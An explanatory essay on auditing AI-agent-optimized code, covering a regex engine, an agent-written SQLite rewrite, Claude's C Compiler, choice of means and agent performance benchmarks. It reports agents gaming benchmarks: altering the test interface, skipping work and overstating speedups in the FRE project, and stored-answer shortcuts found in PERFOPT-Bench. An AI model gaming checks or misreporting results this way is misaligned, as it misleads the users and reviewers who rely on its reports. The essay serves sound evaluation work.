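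| Stage of the work | Rebar, compared with the regex crate | ripgrep holdout, compared with the regex crate |
|---|---|---|
| After about a month | 1.4 times faster (agent's figure) | 10 times slower, with some runs too long to finish |
| After Luu mentioned the holdout | | 2.4 times slower, or 4 times on the tests that seemed to matter |
| With rebar's own interface restored | 1.5 times slower | |
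| After a few more hours | 1.28 times faster (agent's figure) | |
| With further cheating removed | 1.4 times slower | |
| After another night | 1.5 times faster (agent's figure) | |

Luu stopped there without auditing the last figure. Each time he did audit a claimed speedup on rebar, it turned into a slowdown.

Luu aimed to write the essay in about half an hour, and he warns that its figures are more likely than usual to be wrong. FRE kept changing while he wrote, so figures from different stages may describe different versions. He also ran the comparison on a processor with special instructions that FRE was written to use, which he says arguably made the comparison unfair. The original claim is still unlikely to hold, because the errors he found favoured FRE by a wide margin.

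### Three different faults

FRE's poor showing had three causes, and each calls for a different check.

Overfitting is the hardest of them to measure. An overfitted program does the work on the benchmark and is fast there, but its speed depends on features of those particular tests. The remaining factor of 1.6 between rebar and the holdout is a rough estimate of how much FRE had overfitted by then. Some of that gap may exist because FRE's design happens to suit the searches in rebar better than the ones in ripgrep's benchmarks.

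Benchmark gaming means raising the score by changing what is measured or by skipping the work. FRE's changed interface is an example of the first, and its match count is an example of the second. A holdout does not reliably expose gaming, because new tests that call the engine through the same altered interface can show the same false gain. Luu found these problems by looking at individual results and what the tests did.

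The match count is a debatable case, because FRE's answer was correct and a correctness test could not have caught the shortcut. Compilers often replace a calculation with its result when they can work it out in advance, and nobody calls that cheating. But a search benchmark is meant to measure how fast an engine searches text, and FRE's time does not measure that because it read no text. The shortcut would also help hardly anyone, since few people need to count the matches of a pattern that always matches once.

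The runs that never finished suffered from algorithmic blow-up, in which running time grows much faster with input size than it needs to. Luu does not say which algorithm or inputs were responsible. The cause may have been exponential backtracking, or quadratic growth if the text was long, as it was in benspiller's test of Python.

A footnote by Luu may hint at why some runs didn't finish. It concerns FRE's compiled mode, which translates a regex into machine code before searching. The patterns on which this mode is slower than the regex crate tend to be complex ones for which the crate has a better algorithm and FRE falls back on a naive one. But the agent spent much less time on the compiled mode than on the main engine, so this explanation may not apply to the unfinished runs.

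The blow-up is the most serious of the three faults for someone deciding whether to use FRE. A program that has overfitted by a constant factor may be 2.4 times slower than its rival on both small and large files. With a blow-up, the slowdown factor grows with the input, so any single figure for it is valid only for the sizes tested.

### FRE on Luu's own searches

FRE turned out to be useful more narrowly, for long searches. Compiling a regex in this mode can take several seconds, which is too long for most searches but may save time overall on one that lasts minutes. Luu had an agent modify ripgrep so that it starts searching with its normal engine, compiles the regex at the same time, and switches to the compiled version when it is ready.

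The test used real searches that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had run on his computer. A few very simple long searches became two to four times as fast. On a more representative holdout set, limited to searches for which the compiled mode should be switched on, the gain was about 7%, which is a better guide to what a user would notice.

In a separate experiment, an agent tuned FRE's main engine on some of the recorded searches and then tested it on later ones. After one round of tuning, the engine was 2% faster than standard ripgrep on the later searches. This is a small margin, but FRE had been 2.4 times slower than ripgrep's usual engine on the public benchmarks. The improvement probably did not come from memorizing patterns, since about 94% of the patterns in Luu's records occurred only once.

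The recorded searches also show why an average would be a poor guide to what Luu wanted. Over about a month on one laptop, 99% of the searches finished within a minute, but the slowest 0.1% took almost ten minutes or more, and the longest took nearly two hours. Luu cared more about the long searches, so he was willing to slow down the short ones a little. Someone with different searches might reasonably choose the opposite. Luu acknowledges that tuning for past searches can go wrong if the user's needs change.

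### The database that passed its tests

In the second audit, the evidence in the program's favour was passing tests rather than a speed score. In early March 2026, a writer known as @KatanaLarp compared SQLite with a language model's Rust rewrite of it, which was about 576,000 lines long. According to gu-log's *Your LLM Isn't Writing Correct Code* (2026), a summary of the audit, the rewrite compiled, passed all its tests, and could read and write SQLite's files. According to its documentation, it also had an interface that would let it replace SQLite in existing programs.

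The auditor then timed looking up a row by its primary key, the column that identifies each row, such as a customer number. This is one of the simplest things a database does, and the rewrite took 20,171 times as long as SQLite.

The audited program is very probably FrankenSQLite, a Rust rewrite of SQLite. The audit does not name the program, but it quotes a function that also appears in FrankenSQLite. The function is part of the planner, which determines how a database finds the rows that match a query.

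SQLite keeps the rows of a table in a B-tree, a structure sorted by a key. A search starts at the top of the tree, and each step rules out most of the remaining rows. The number of comparisons grows with the logarithm of the number of rows, so searching a million rows takes only about 20. According to SQLite's documentation, the key is normally a hidden whole number called the rowid. A column declared as `INTEGER PRIMARY KEY` becomes another name for the rowid.

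Suppose a table of users has a column `id` declared in this way. The conditions `WHERE id = 5` and `WHERE rowid = 5` then pick out the same row, and the database can use the same fast search for both. But the planner code in *fsqlite-planner 0.1.8*, published on docs.rs, recognizes the rowid only by its built-in names:

```
name == "rowid" || name == "_rowid_" || name == "oid"
```

A query for a given `id` then goes through these steps:

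1. The planner compares the column name `id` with the three built-in names. None of them matches, so it does not choose the fast search by rowid.
2. It looks for a separate index on `id`, which would be another sorted structure for finding rows. There is normally no such index, because the table itself is already sorted by `id`.
3. It falls back on a scan. The database reads the first row, compares its `id` with the one it wants, and moves on to the next row until it reaches the end of the table.

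The scan even continues after it has found the right row, because the planner's generated instructions don't include one to stop. The planner also cannot identify `id` as the primary key, because in this version it receives only each column's name, type and default value.

FrankenSQLite's fast search exists, and the planner uses it for a query that says `rowid`. People who name their key column `id` or `customer_number`, as most do, get the scan. The difference grows with the table:

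| Rows in the table | Comparisons in a tree search | Rows read in a scan | Approximate ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 7 | 100 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 14 | 10,000 | 700 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |

The figure of 20,171 therefore depends on the size of the table. If reading a row takes about as long as making a comparison, the scan alone would explain a ratio of that size on a table of around 370,000 rows. On a smaller table, other inefficiencies must have contributed. With the scan, looking up every row once would also take quadratic rather than linear time, much as inserting colliding items did in the hash tables that Crosby and Wallach attacked.

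### Why the tests did not catch the scan

A scan returns the right row, so a test that checks only the answer will pass. FrankenSQLite's documentation, as quoted on Hacker News, describes tests written in Rust, tests on automatically generated inputs, and a comparison of the program's output with saved output from SQLite. All of these can pass even when a query takes far too long.

The project did not run SQLite's own test scripts because, according to its documentation, they were too closely tied to SQLite's programming interface to be carried over. Some commenters objected that no program can be a viable replacement for SQLite without passing them. That is a fair point about correctness, but more tests would not have found the slow lookup unless they measured time or examined how the planner found the row.

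Small examples also hide the problem. The sample program in FrankenSQLite's *fsqlite 0.3.17*, the page for a later release, creates a table with an `INTEGER PRIMARY KEY` column called `id`, adds one user and looks that user up by `id`. The audit found this type of query to be slow, but with one row in the table, a scan takes no longer than a search. The page mentions neither the audit nor a fix. The project has continued, but it is uncertain whether current versions still scan the table.

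This program was slow at looking up a row by its primary key, which is one of the most common operations in any database. FRE also hung on some searches outside its benchmark suite, but a reviewer could argue that those searches were unusual. A test suite can miss a problem that nearly every user would run into if none of its tests measures the affected behavior.

### Checks that exposed the faults

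Each of the checks that exposed these faults took little work. Running FRE on ripgrep's benchmarks revealed both the overfitting and the blow-up. Comparing the agent's version of rebar with the original revealed the changed interface, and looking closely at individual results revealed the skipped work. For the SQLite rewrite, timing one basic operation against the original program exposed the problem, and reading the planner's code explained it.

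They did require a person who knew what to look for. When Luu asked language models to assess performance claims, their verdicts bore some relation to his own but were often quite wrong.

A team can automate part of the audit. DoltLite, a database engine built from SQLite's source code, stores data in a different kind of tree. DoltHub's *How fast is DoltLite* (2026) describes how the company times every proposed change against ordinary SQLite, using tables of 100,000 rows. DoltHub runs the whole suite of tests with four types of key, including integers. A change fails if any single test takes more than 2.5 times as long as in SQLite, or if a group of tests takes more than twice as long on average. On a test that looks up single rows, DoltLite took 1.24 times as long as SQLite when working in memory.

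FrankenSQLite's scan would almost certainly fail this check. On a table of 100,000 rows, a scan reads every row, while a tree search needs about 17 comparisons, so even a rough measurement would show a difference far above 2.5. Because the limit applies to individual tests, good results elsewhere can't make up for one very slow operation. But the rule covers only the operations in the suite, and it works only if the tests still measure what they are supposed to, which FRE's agent had changed.

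### What two cases cannot show about frequency

Neither audit shows how often agents produce code like this. Both became known because someone found a striking failure, and an agent-written program that passed an audit would have attracted much less attention. Luu says he sees a misleading performance claim at least once a week, but he also thinks many companies are probably making real gains without announcing them. A reviewer can't turn his weekly sightings into a rate without knowing how many real gains go unannounced.

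FRE is an especially poor basis for an estimate because Luu left out the usual safeguards on purpose. He reports that he avoided overfitting in another project, a program that plays the board game Azul, without outsized effort. The FRE result shows what one agent did with little supervision, and it may not hold for a team that checks its work along the way.

To estimate a rate, researchers would have to choose a set of agent-optimized programs before knowing how they perform, and then audit all of them in the same way. Benchmarks with hidden tests come closer to this. The two audits support the narrower conclusion that a program can have a good average on a large benchmark suite, or pass every test, and still be slower than the one it is meant to replace.

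## Choosing the number that sums up the results

In an invented suite of 100 tests, an old program takes 1 millisecond on each test. A new program runs 99 of them 1.5 times as fast and the last one a million times slower. The geometric mean of the speedups is (1.5^99 × 0.000001)^(1/100), or about 1.30, so by this score the new program is 30% faster. But the old program finishes the suite in a tenth of a second, while the new one takes almost 17 minutes, about 10,000 times as long.

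The slow test would have to run for about 8.6 million years to bring the geometric mean down to 1. If the tester excludes that test as a timeout, the geometric mean rises to 1.5, so a program that never finishes the test scores higher than one that finishes it late. With the test included, the median speedup is 1.5 and the arithmetic mean is 1.49. Of the three common means, only the harmonic mean, at about 0.0001, agrees with the total time here.

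### SQLite built with Claude's C Compiler

Real results can be just as lopsided. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that 16 copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel as agents, had written a compiler, a program that translates source code in the programming language C into instructions for the processor. According to *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* (2026), the work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, cost $20,000 and produced 100,000 lines of Rust. The compiler is a useful example because one tester published times for individual operations, but it is a poor guide to what agents can build now because newer models are much stronger.

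*CCC vs GCC* (2026) compares two copies of SQLite, one built with Claude's C Compiler (CCC) and one with GCC, a standard compiler that people have developed since 1987. Both ran the same 42 operations on a table of 100,000 rows and another of 10,000, and gave the same answers. With GCC's optimizations switched off, the GCC copy took 10.3 seconds and the CCC copy took 2 hours 6 minutes, 737 times as long. With GCC's usual optimizations on, the CCC copy took 1,242 times as long as the GCC copy.

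The article gives separate times for eight of the operations:

| Operation | GCC (s) | CCC (s) | Slowdown |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Find rows whose value is not in the other table (`NOT IN`) | 0.047 | 7,432 | 158,129 |
| Join the two tables and group the result | 0.002 | 52.5 | 26,235 |
| Find rows whose value is in the other table (`IN`) | 0.020 | 15.5 | 777 |
| Join the two tables and count the rows | 0.003 | 1.06 | 354 |
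| Update selected rows | 0.016 | 1.31 | 82 |
| Group and sort one table | 1.218 | 8.39 | 6.9 |
| Insert 100,000 rows | 0.065 | 0.113 | 1.7 |
| Delete a table | 0.051 | 0.057 | 1.1 |

The summary of these eight slowdowns can be almost any size, depending on the formula:

| Summary | Slowdown |
|---|---:|
| Harmonic mean | 4.8 |
| Geometric mean | 182 |
| Median | 218 |
| Total time for the eight operations | 5,282 |
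| Arithmetic mean | 23,198 |

None of these figures describes the full suite, because the tester picked the eight operations to show how widely the slowdowns varied. *Systems Benchmarking Crimes*, a list of common faults in published measurements, rejects the idea that part of a standard suite can be "representative" of the whole, and the same objection applies here. The other 34 operations took about 9 seconds in total with GCC and somewhere between 50 and 110 seconds with CCC, so their total time grew by a factor of roughly 5 to 12. If each of them had slowed down threefold, the geometric mean for all 42 operations would be about 6.6, compared with 182 for the eight.

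Even the 737-fold increase in total time comes mostly from one operation, the `NOT IN` query, which accounts for about 98% of the two hours. Without it, the total would have risen about 12- to 18-fold.

### An explanation that falls short

*CCC vs GCC* attributes the `NOT IN` result to inefficient machine code. CCC makes poor use of registers, the processor's few very fast storage slots, and keeps copying values to and from slower memory. The tester estimates that this makes each step about 4 times slower, and that the code runs another 2 to 3 times slower because CCC's larger program no longer fits in the processor's fast cache. The query supposedly compares each of 100,000 rows with 10,000 others, and over those billion steps the slowdown "compounds" to a factor of 158,000.

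A slowdown of this kind stays the same however many steps there are, so if every step takes 12 times as long, a billion steps also take 12 times as long. Multiplied together, the two factors give a slowdown of 8 to 12 times, which leaves a factor of at least 13,000 unexplained.

The GCC version also can't have taken a billion steps, because it finished in 0.047 seconds. That would be 21 billion steps a second, on a processor that runs only a few billion clock cycles a second. It must have done far less work, probably by searching a sorted copy of the smaller table, which takes about 14 comparisons per row, or 1.4 million in all.

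The CCC copy may in fact have scanned the smaller table for every row. A fault in the compiled code could cause this without changing any answers, for instance by corrupting an estimate that SQLite uses to decide how to run a query. A scan would multiply the steps by about 700. Combined with the extra time per step, that would make the query 6,000 to 9,000 times slower, which is much closer to the reported slowdown but still too small. The tester also suggests that SQLite's main execution function might run more than 100 times slower under CCC. That would explain the rest, but inserting 100,000 rows uses the same function and was only 1.7 times slower.

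`NOT IN` queries are a known hazard in other databases. CYBERTEC, which works with the database PostgreSQL, describes one that ran for 45 minutes because its work grew with the square of the amount of data. It quotes a warning from PostgreSQL's users that such queries can look fine in small tests and then slow down by a factor of 100,000 or more. PostgreSQL is a different program, so this may not explain the SQLite result, and nobody appears to have published a diagnosis. One could check by repeating the query on tables half the size. The slowdown should stay near 158,000 if each step takes a fixed amount of extra time, and fall sharply if the CCC copy uses a worse method.

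### Milder results for the same compiler

Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical article with real measurements, tests the compiler on the eight programs written purely in C in SPEC CPU2017, a standard processor benchmark. Performance fell by somewhat more than 70% on average, so the programs took over three times as long. The smallest loss was under 35%. One program, itself a version of GCC, kept crashing on one of the three processors. On the other two, it ran at about a quarter of its normal speed when it finished.

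In *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, Gnanasekaran timed a simulator of a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer, over 47 million steps. Compiled with Claude C Compiler (CCC), the simulator was 2.76 times slower than with GCC with optimizations and 12% faster than with GCC without them. Gnanasekaran saw no "performance cliffs", based on repeated runs of the same input that took nearly the same time. Such runs show how steady one measurement is, but they can't reveal a different input on which the program would be thousands of times slower.

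These test results are consistent with the SQLite run. Inefficient machine code plausibly makes most programs a few times slower, and something else went wrong in a few database queries. A reviewer who saw only the SPEC average would have no reason to expect a query to run for two hours.

### The dispute over means

Researchers have argued since the 1980s about which mean to use. *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (Fleming and Wallace, 1986) makes the best-known case for the geometric mean. It warns that speedups depend on the choice of baseline, and that with some means, changing the baseline can change which system ranks first.

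Smith (1988) disagreed in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, and used three imaginary computers to explain why. Each computer runs two programs, and each program performs 100 million arithmetic operations. The rates below are in millions of operations per second.

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Program 1 (s) | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Program 2 (s) | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
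| Total time (s) | 1,001 | 110 | 40 |
| Arithmetic mean rate | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean rate | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean rate | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

The first two computers illustrate Fleming and Wallace's point. With computer 1 as the baseline, computer 2 has speedups of 0.1 and 10, and their arithmetic mean is 5.05. Making computer 2 the baseline gives computer 1 speedups of 10 and 0.1, with the same mean. The arithmetic mean therefore makes each computer appear about five times as fast as the other. The geometric mean avoids this contradiction because it is 1 with either baseline.

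Smith's answer was that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". Computer 2 finishes both programs in about a ninth of the time, and the geometric mean calls it a tie. Smith took the time needed for a given amount of work as the ultimate measure of performance, and the harmonic mean of the rates follows it exactly. If each of n programs performs F operations and program i takes time Tᵢ, its rate is F/Tᵢ, and the harmonic mean is

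n / (T₁/F + T₂/F + … + Tₙ/F) = nF / (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ)

When programs perform equal numbers of operations, the harmonic mean of their rates is the total number of operations divided by the total time. Smith held one program at a rate of 1 and raised the other from 1 to 1,000. The harmonic mean stays below 2, which is right because speeding up one of two equally long programs can at most halve the total time. The geometric mean rises to about 32 and the arithmetic mean to about 500.

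A tie between computers 1 and 2 would be correct for some users. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook supplement whose example has the same 9.1-fold gap, calculates that the two computers would be equally fast for someone who ran the first program 100 times as often as the second. With Smith's figures, that workload takes 1,100 seconds on either computer. The supplement recommends measuring a real workload and weighting each program by how often it runs.

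*R.I.P. Geomean Speedup* (Eeckhout, 2024) again argues for the harmonic mean, this time of speedups, with each test weighted to represent equal work or equal time. In the equal-time case, every test takes the old program the same time b, so the new program takes b/sᵢ on a test with speedup sᵢ. The old program's total time divided by the new program's is then exactly the harmonic mean of the speedups, which is why the harmonic mean matched the total time in the invented suite.

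The arithmetic and harmonic means swap roles when the ratios are slowdowns, because the harmonic mean of a set of speedups is the inverse of the arithmetic mean of the corresponding slowdowns. For the eight SQLite operations, the equal-time method therefore gives the arithmetic mean slowdown of 23,198, while the harmonic mean of 4.8 is the most flattering summary in the table. If a report gives "the harmonic mean" without saying whether the ratios are speedups or slowdowns, readers can't tell which of these two summaries it used.

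Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, defends the geometric mean for benchmark suites. Nematallah objects that Eeckhout and Smith assume the tests run one after another as a single job. A test's length in SPEC is largely arbitrary. On one server, a Perl test takes 503 seconds and a video-encoding test takes 113, but that doesn't make Perl 4.5 times as important. If a 10% gain should count equally on any test, the geometric mean is the right score. For the sections of one program, where a second saved anywhere is worth the same, Nematallah recommends a weighted harmonic mean of the speedups.

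The choice of mean can change which machine ranks higher. Among more than 9,000 published SPEC results, Nematallah found two machines where one had a slightly higher arithmetic mean but the other had a 19% higher harmonic mean.

Nematallah's argument is persuasive when all the speedups are fairly close to 1, but much weaker when some ratios are extreme. In a geometric mean, 34 tests that run 1.5 times as fast almost exactly cancel one that runs a million times slower, though few users would consider them equal. In the invented suite, those 34 tests save about 11 milliseconds in total, while the slow one adds nearly 17 minutes.

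*Towards a Statistical Methodology to Evaluate Program Speedups and their Optimisation Techniques* (2009) rejects all three unweighted means, because a small gain on a program that runs for three days can be worth more than a large one on a program that runs for three seconds. It proposes weighting the programs instead, but someone still has to choose the weights. When Peng, Hu and colleagues (2026) timed bug fixes written by agents in *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike*, they avoided the problem by leaving out any task with more than one relevant test, partly because merging the times would hide what each test contributed.

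### Runs that never finish

When a run crashes or exceeds a time limit, the tester has to leave it out of these formulas or invent a number for it. Dolan and Moré, in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, point out that leaving out every problem on which any program failed is unfair to the most reliable programs, which lose credit for problems that only they could solve. They also object to inventing a penalty for failed runs, because its size is subjective.

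Organizers of competitions between SAT solvers, programs that determine whether a logical formula can be true, commonly accept that drawback. The PAR-2 rule counts an unfinished run as twice the time limit, and PAR-10 counts it as ten times the limit. The solver with the lowest average time wins.

The SQLite figures show how much the treatment matters. The tester let every operation finish, but a limit of 60 seconds would have stopped the `NOT IN` query and none of the other seven published ones. The results for those eight would then have been:

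| Treatment of the `NOT IN` query | Geometric mean of slowdowns | Slowdown in total time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Let it finish | 182 | 5,282 |
| Leave it out | 69 | 57 |
| Count it as no slower than before | 41 | 56 |
| Count it as 60 seconds | 100 | 98 |
| Count it as 120 seconds (PAR-2) | 109 | 140 |
| Count it as 600 seconds (PAR-10) | 133 | 477 |

Even the PAR-10 penalty understates the increase in total time by a factor of 11. But with a one-hour limit, PAR-2 would count the query as 7,200 seconds, close to its real time of 7,432. A penalized average therefore means little unless the report also gives the time limit and the number of runs that reached it.

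Some benchmarks for coding agents score a failure as if the agent had changed nothing, while others score it as zero. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 32 scientific programs to speed up and takes the geometric mean of the speedups, counting any result that is incorrect or no faster as a speedup of 1. A program that became a million times slower would score the same as one the agent never touched. *AscendGYM* (2026), a benchmark for code that runs on specialized AI processors, likewise keeps the original program when the agent finds no improvement. *HPC-Bench* (2026) gives an incorrect program a speedup of zero. That rule would not work with a geometric mean, because a single zero would make the whole mean zero.

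Counting a failure as 1 makes sense if the user would notice the problem and keep the old program. It is misleading when nobody notices until the new program is in use, as with the slow searches and lookups in FRE and the SQLite rewrite.

Accelerate Bench's main score is the average share of running time saved, counting failures as zero. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranks first with 67.4%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 59.4%, but Opus has the higher geometric mean of the speedups, 3.94 to Sonnet's 3.83. The geometric mean gives more weight to large speedups. Going from 10 times as fast to 100 times as fast raises the time saved only from 90% to 99%, but it multiplies that test's factor in the geometric mean by ten. Sonnet made all 32 programs at least 1.25 times as fast. Three of Opus's runs count as failures because its provider's safety system stopped them.

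SWE-fficiency, another benchmark for agents, has the opposite weakness. It divides the agent's speedup on each of 498 tasks by a human expert's speedup, raises any ratio below 0.001 to 0.001, and takes the harmonic mean of the ratios. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that, for each of eight agents, the ten worst tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in the score. For one agent, a single task carried a third of the weight. When they raised the minimum ratio to 0.5, which limits how much one task can lower the score, six of the eight agents changed rank.

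An agent can get a very low ratio in SWE-fficiency without making anything slower, because the benchmark treats a failed change as no change. If the expert made a program 1,000 times as fast and the agent's attempt failed, the ratio is 0.001. Chen and colleagues accept that severe penalties can be reasonable, but they object that readers can't tell whether a low rank reflects weak results in general or a handful of failures.

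### Maximum slowdown and percentiles

Reporting the largest slowdown next to the average avoids most of this trouble, because good results on other tests can't reduce the largest slowdown. That figure is a million in the invented suite and 158,129 for SQLite. DoltHub's limit for individual tests follows the same principle.

The maximum covers only the inputs that someone tried, and very short baseline times can distort it. GCC's time for the second-slowest SQLite operation was 0.002 seconds. If that figure is rounded to the nearest millisecond, the true slowdown could be from 21,000 to 35,000 times.

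Percentiles are less sensitive to a single odd measurement, so they can also hide a single severe failure. In the invented suite, 99 of the 100 tests finish in 0.67 milliseconds, so the 99th percentile is 0.67 milliseconds however long the slow test takes. A suite needs many more than 100 tests before a high percentile gives much information about rare failures.

The worst result in real data can also be far above the 99th percentile. In Luu's log of an agent's ripgrep searches, the longest search took nearly two hours, about 120 times the 99th percentile of almost a minute.

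A delay that affects only one search in a hundred can also affect most jobs if each job runs many searches. If an agent runs 100 searches and the delays are independent, the probability that at least one exceeds the 99th percentile is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real delays probably cluster, which would lower the share of jobs affected but make the waits worse for a few.

A long time in such a log may not be the program's fault. Luu mainly blames the agent's habit of searching huge temporary directories full of generated files, and then the whole machine if it finds nothing. Any search program would be slow at that. Percentiles of running time show how long users wait, but to find out whether a new program made the waits worse, a reviewer has to run the old program on the same files and measure the slowdown on each search.

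### Performance profiles

Dolan and Moré's alternative to a single number is a curve called a performance profile. For each test, it compares a program's time with that of the fastest program on the same test. If program s takes time t(p,s) on test p, its ratio is

r(p,s) = t(p,s) / (shortest time of any program on p)

The profile ρₛ(τ) is the share of tests on which this ratio is at most τ. At τ = 1, it gives the share of tests on which the program was the fastest. At τ = 2, 10 or 1,000, it gives the share on which the program was within that factor of the fastest. An unfinished run doesn't count at any τ, so the curve levels off at the share of tests that the program completed. There is therefore no need to drop failures or choose a penalty for them.

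In the invented suite, the new program's curve starts at 0.99 because it wins 99 of the 100 tests. The old program's curve starts at 0.01 and jumps to 1 at τ = 1.5, because it never takes more than 1.5 times as long as the fastest program. The new program's curve stays at 0.99 until τ reaches a million. A reader can see from the curves that the new program is usually faster but is far slower on 1% of the tests.

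Dolan and Moré tried the method on four programs for solving optimization problems, with a limit of one hour per problem. In one group of problems, LOQO was the fastest on about 61%. SNOPT was fastest less often but solved the most problems, more than 90%, so it best suited users who cared most about getting an answer. The better choice depends on how much delay the user can tolerate, which no average would have shown.

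They consider it an advantage that a single test can move the curve by at most 1/n, where n is the number of tests. This stops one strange result from deciding the comparison, as it can in SWE-fficiency. But one catastrophic test in 1,000 lowers the curve by only 0.001, which is almost invisible on a printed graph. A profile therefore still needs the maximum slowdown and the number of unfinished runs beside it.

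*Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* (2017) recommends performance profiles because they combine speed and success rate, and *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (2026) still lists them among the most widely used tools in that field. Gould and Scott's *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software* urges caution in reading them. *Nested Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software* (2018) explains that a profile of three or more programs shows which one is most often close to the best, but does not reliably rank the others, because removing the best program changes the others' ratios. This problem doesn't arise when a reviewer compares only an old program with its replacement.

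Some benchmarks for agents already report part of such a curve. Accelerate Bench gives the share of tasks on which the agent's program is correct and reaches a speedup of at least 1.25 or 2, and AscendGYM uses a similar measure. But both benchmarks only use thresholds of 1 or more, so they group a program that is slightly slower with one that is a million times slower. Adding thresholds below 1 would separate them, and would only require recording how slow each program was.

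## Choosing test inputs, and what benchmarks of agents leave out

Benchmark designers choose the inputs used to test coding agents' code, whichever summary of the results they report. The four benchmarks compared below check for wrong answers, and one also checks thoroughly for cheating, but none includes a search for inputs that make the new code slow.

### How the benchmarks score an agent

These benchmarks share a basic design. The agent receives a working program, which serves as the baseline, and an instruction to make it faster. An evaluation program then checks the new version's output, often on tests the agent has not seen, and times both versions on the same inputs. Some benchmarks also time a human expert's version to show how large a speedup was possible.

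SWE-fficiency and GSO take their tasks from real software projects. SWE-fficiency compares an agent's speedups with an expert's, and GSO reports the share of its 102 tasks that the agent solves. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites results from 2025, when agents reached less than 0.23 times the expert's speedup on SWE-fficiency and solved under 5% of the tasks in GSO. Agents have improved a lot since then, so these figures are a poor guide to their current abilities.

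Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PerfCodeBench*, assembled 1,854 smaller tasks in six programming languages. The model sees the code once and returns a replacement, so this is a test of code generation rather than of an agent that can measure and revise its work. The main score is the share of the expert's time saving that the model achieves:

(baseline time − model's time) / (baseline time − expert's time)

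Any result below 0 counts as 0, and any result above 1 counts as 1. If the baseline takes 10 seconds and the expert's version takes 2, a model's version that takes 4 seconds scores 0.75. A version that takes 11 seconds scores 0, and one that takes three hours can't score any lower. In practice, a time limit based on the baseline's speed would stop the three-hour run, which would count as a failure.

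The upper limit of 1 on the score also hides information. In one Python task, which picks the highest-scoring items from a list, the baseline took 11.8 seconds, the expert's version 1.07 seconds and GPT-5.4's version 0.029 seconds. The paper prints only part of GPT-5.4's code, and that part uses the same method as the expert's, so it doesn't explain why GPT-5.4's version was 37 times faster than the expert's. The rest may contain a real improvement or a shortcut, and the score is 1 either way.

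GPT-5.4 produced correct code on 71.25% of tasks, the highest rate of any model, but its main score averages 66.27%, below GPT-5's leading 73.99%. That average covers only tasks the paper calls "comparable", which evidently leaves out most failures. Qwen3.6-27B produced correct code on 4.26% of tasks and still averages 65.07%. In a separate table for tasks that run on ordinary processors, failures appear to count as zero, and GPT-5.4 leads GPT-5 by 68.67% to 64.74%.

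*PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has only 12 tasks, but they are larger C programs, totaling about 668,000 lines of code. The paper reports the speedup on every task as well as the averages.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Main score | How a slowdown affects the results | Published results |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | Harmonic mean of speedups relative to an expert's | Lowers the average, down to a minimum ratio of 0.001 | Under 0.23 (2025) |
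| GSO | 102 | Share of tasks solved | Counts as an unsolved task | Under 5% (2025) |
| PerfCodeBench | 1,854 | Average share of the expert's time saving | Counts as 0, whatever its size | Up to 73.99% (2026) |
| PERFOPT-Bench | 12 | Speedup on each task | Appears as its own entry | Geometric means from 3.1 to 9.9 (2026) |

All four benchmarks use inputs fixed in advance. PerfCodeBench varies the size and density of the data between versions of a task, but its designers did not choose the inputs to make code run slowly.

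### How PERFOPT-Bench screens for shortcuts

In May 2026, Cui and colleagues tested seven combinations of a language model and an agent framework, the software through which a model reads files, runs commands and edits code. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents could see the code, a task description and a test script, but not the final evaluation program, its inputs or the reference solution.

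In the first round, a few programs were faster than ordinary optimization could easily explain, one of them by a factor of 492.8. The researchers dealt with such cases in three steps:

1. An automated screen flagged suspicious results. The instructions for reviewers list what to look for, including stored answers, altered timers, a reduced workload and code that works only on the public examples.
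2. A performance expert examined the test results, the measurement logs, the code and the steps the agent had taken.
3. If the expert found a shortcut, the researchers discarded the result, added explicit rules to the task and evaluated the agent again.

They found seven shortcuts, six by GPT-5.5 and one by Kimi K2.6. In several of them, the program produced the expected answers without doing the work. One of the added rules requires a dictionary lookup to return the value that the program stored, and forbids calculating it from the key. Another requires the program to go through a list one element at a time.

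GPT-5.5 and Kimi had both used the same kind of shortcut on a task to speed up a program that solves systems of equations. Under the stricter rules, GPT-5.5 still made the program 13.1 times as fast, while Kimi's version was 1% slower than the baseline. A reviewer therefore can't tell from an inflated score whether the agent could do the job without the shortcut.

The screening could have missed a shortcut with an unremarkable speedup, because a single expert reviewed only the suspicious cases.

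### Why each speedup needs its own workload and hardware

Cui and colleagues treat each speedup as an "environment-conditioned claim", one that holds for a particular workload, processor and compiler. They measured everything on one Windows PC, and a change that speeds up a program on one processor can slow it down on another.

Whether a change counts as cheating can depend on the workload. Developers often study how people use a program and tune it for that use. This is sound engineering if the program will only do that kind of work, but it is a shortcut if the program is meant to be fast in general. The researchers' test is whether the gain remains when someone replaces the benchmark's data with equivalent data. Like FRE's holdout, this test can expose overfitting, but it is less likely to expose an algorithmic blow-up because equivalent data will usually resemble the data it replaces.

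The speedups also depend on how the researchers built the tasks. They added inefficiencies to open-source code, so a tenfold gain on these tasks partly reflects the removal of those inefficiencies. It isn't evidence that an agent could make a well-tuned program ten times as fast.

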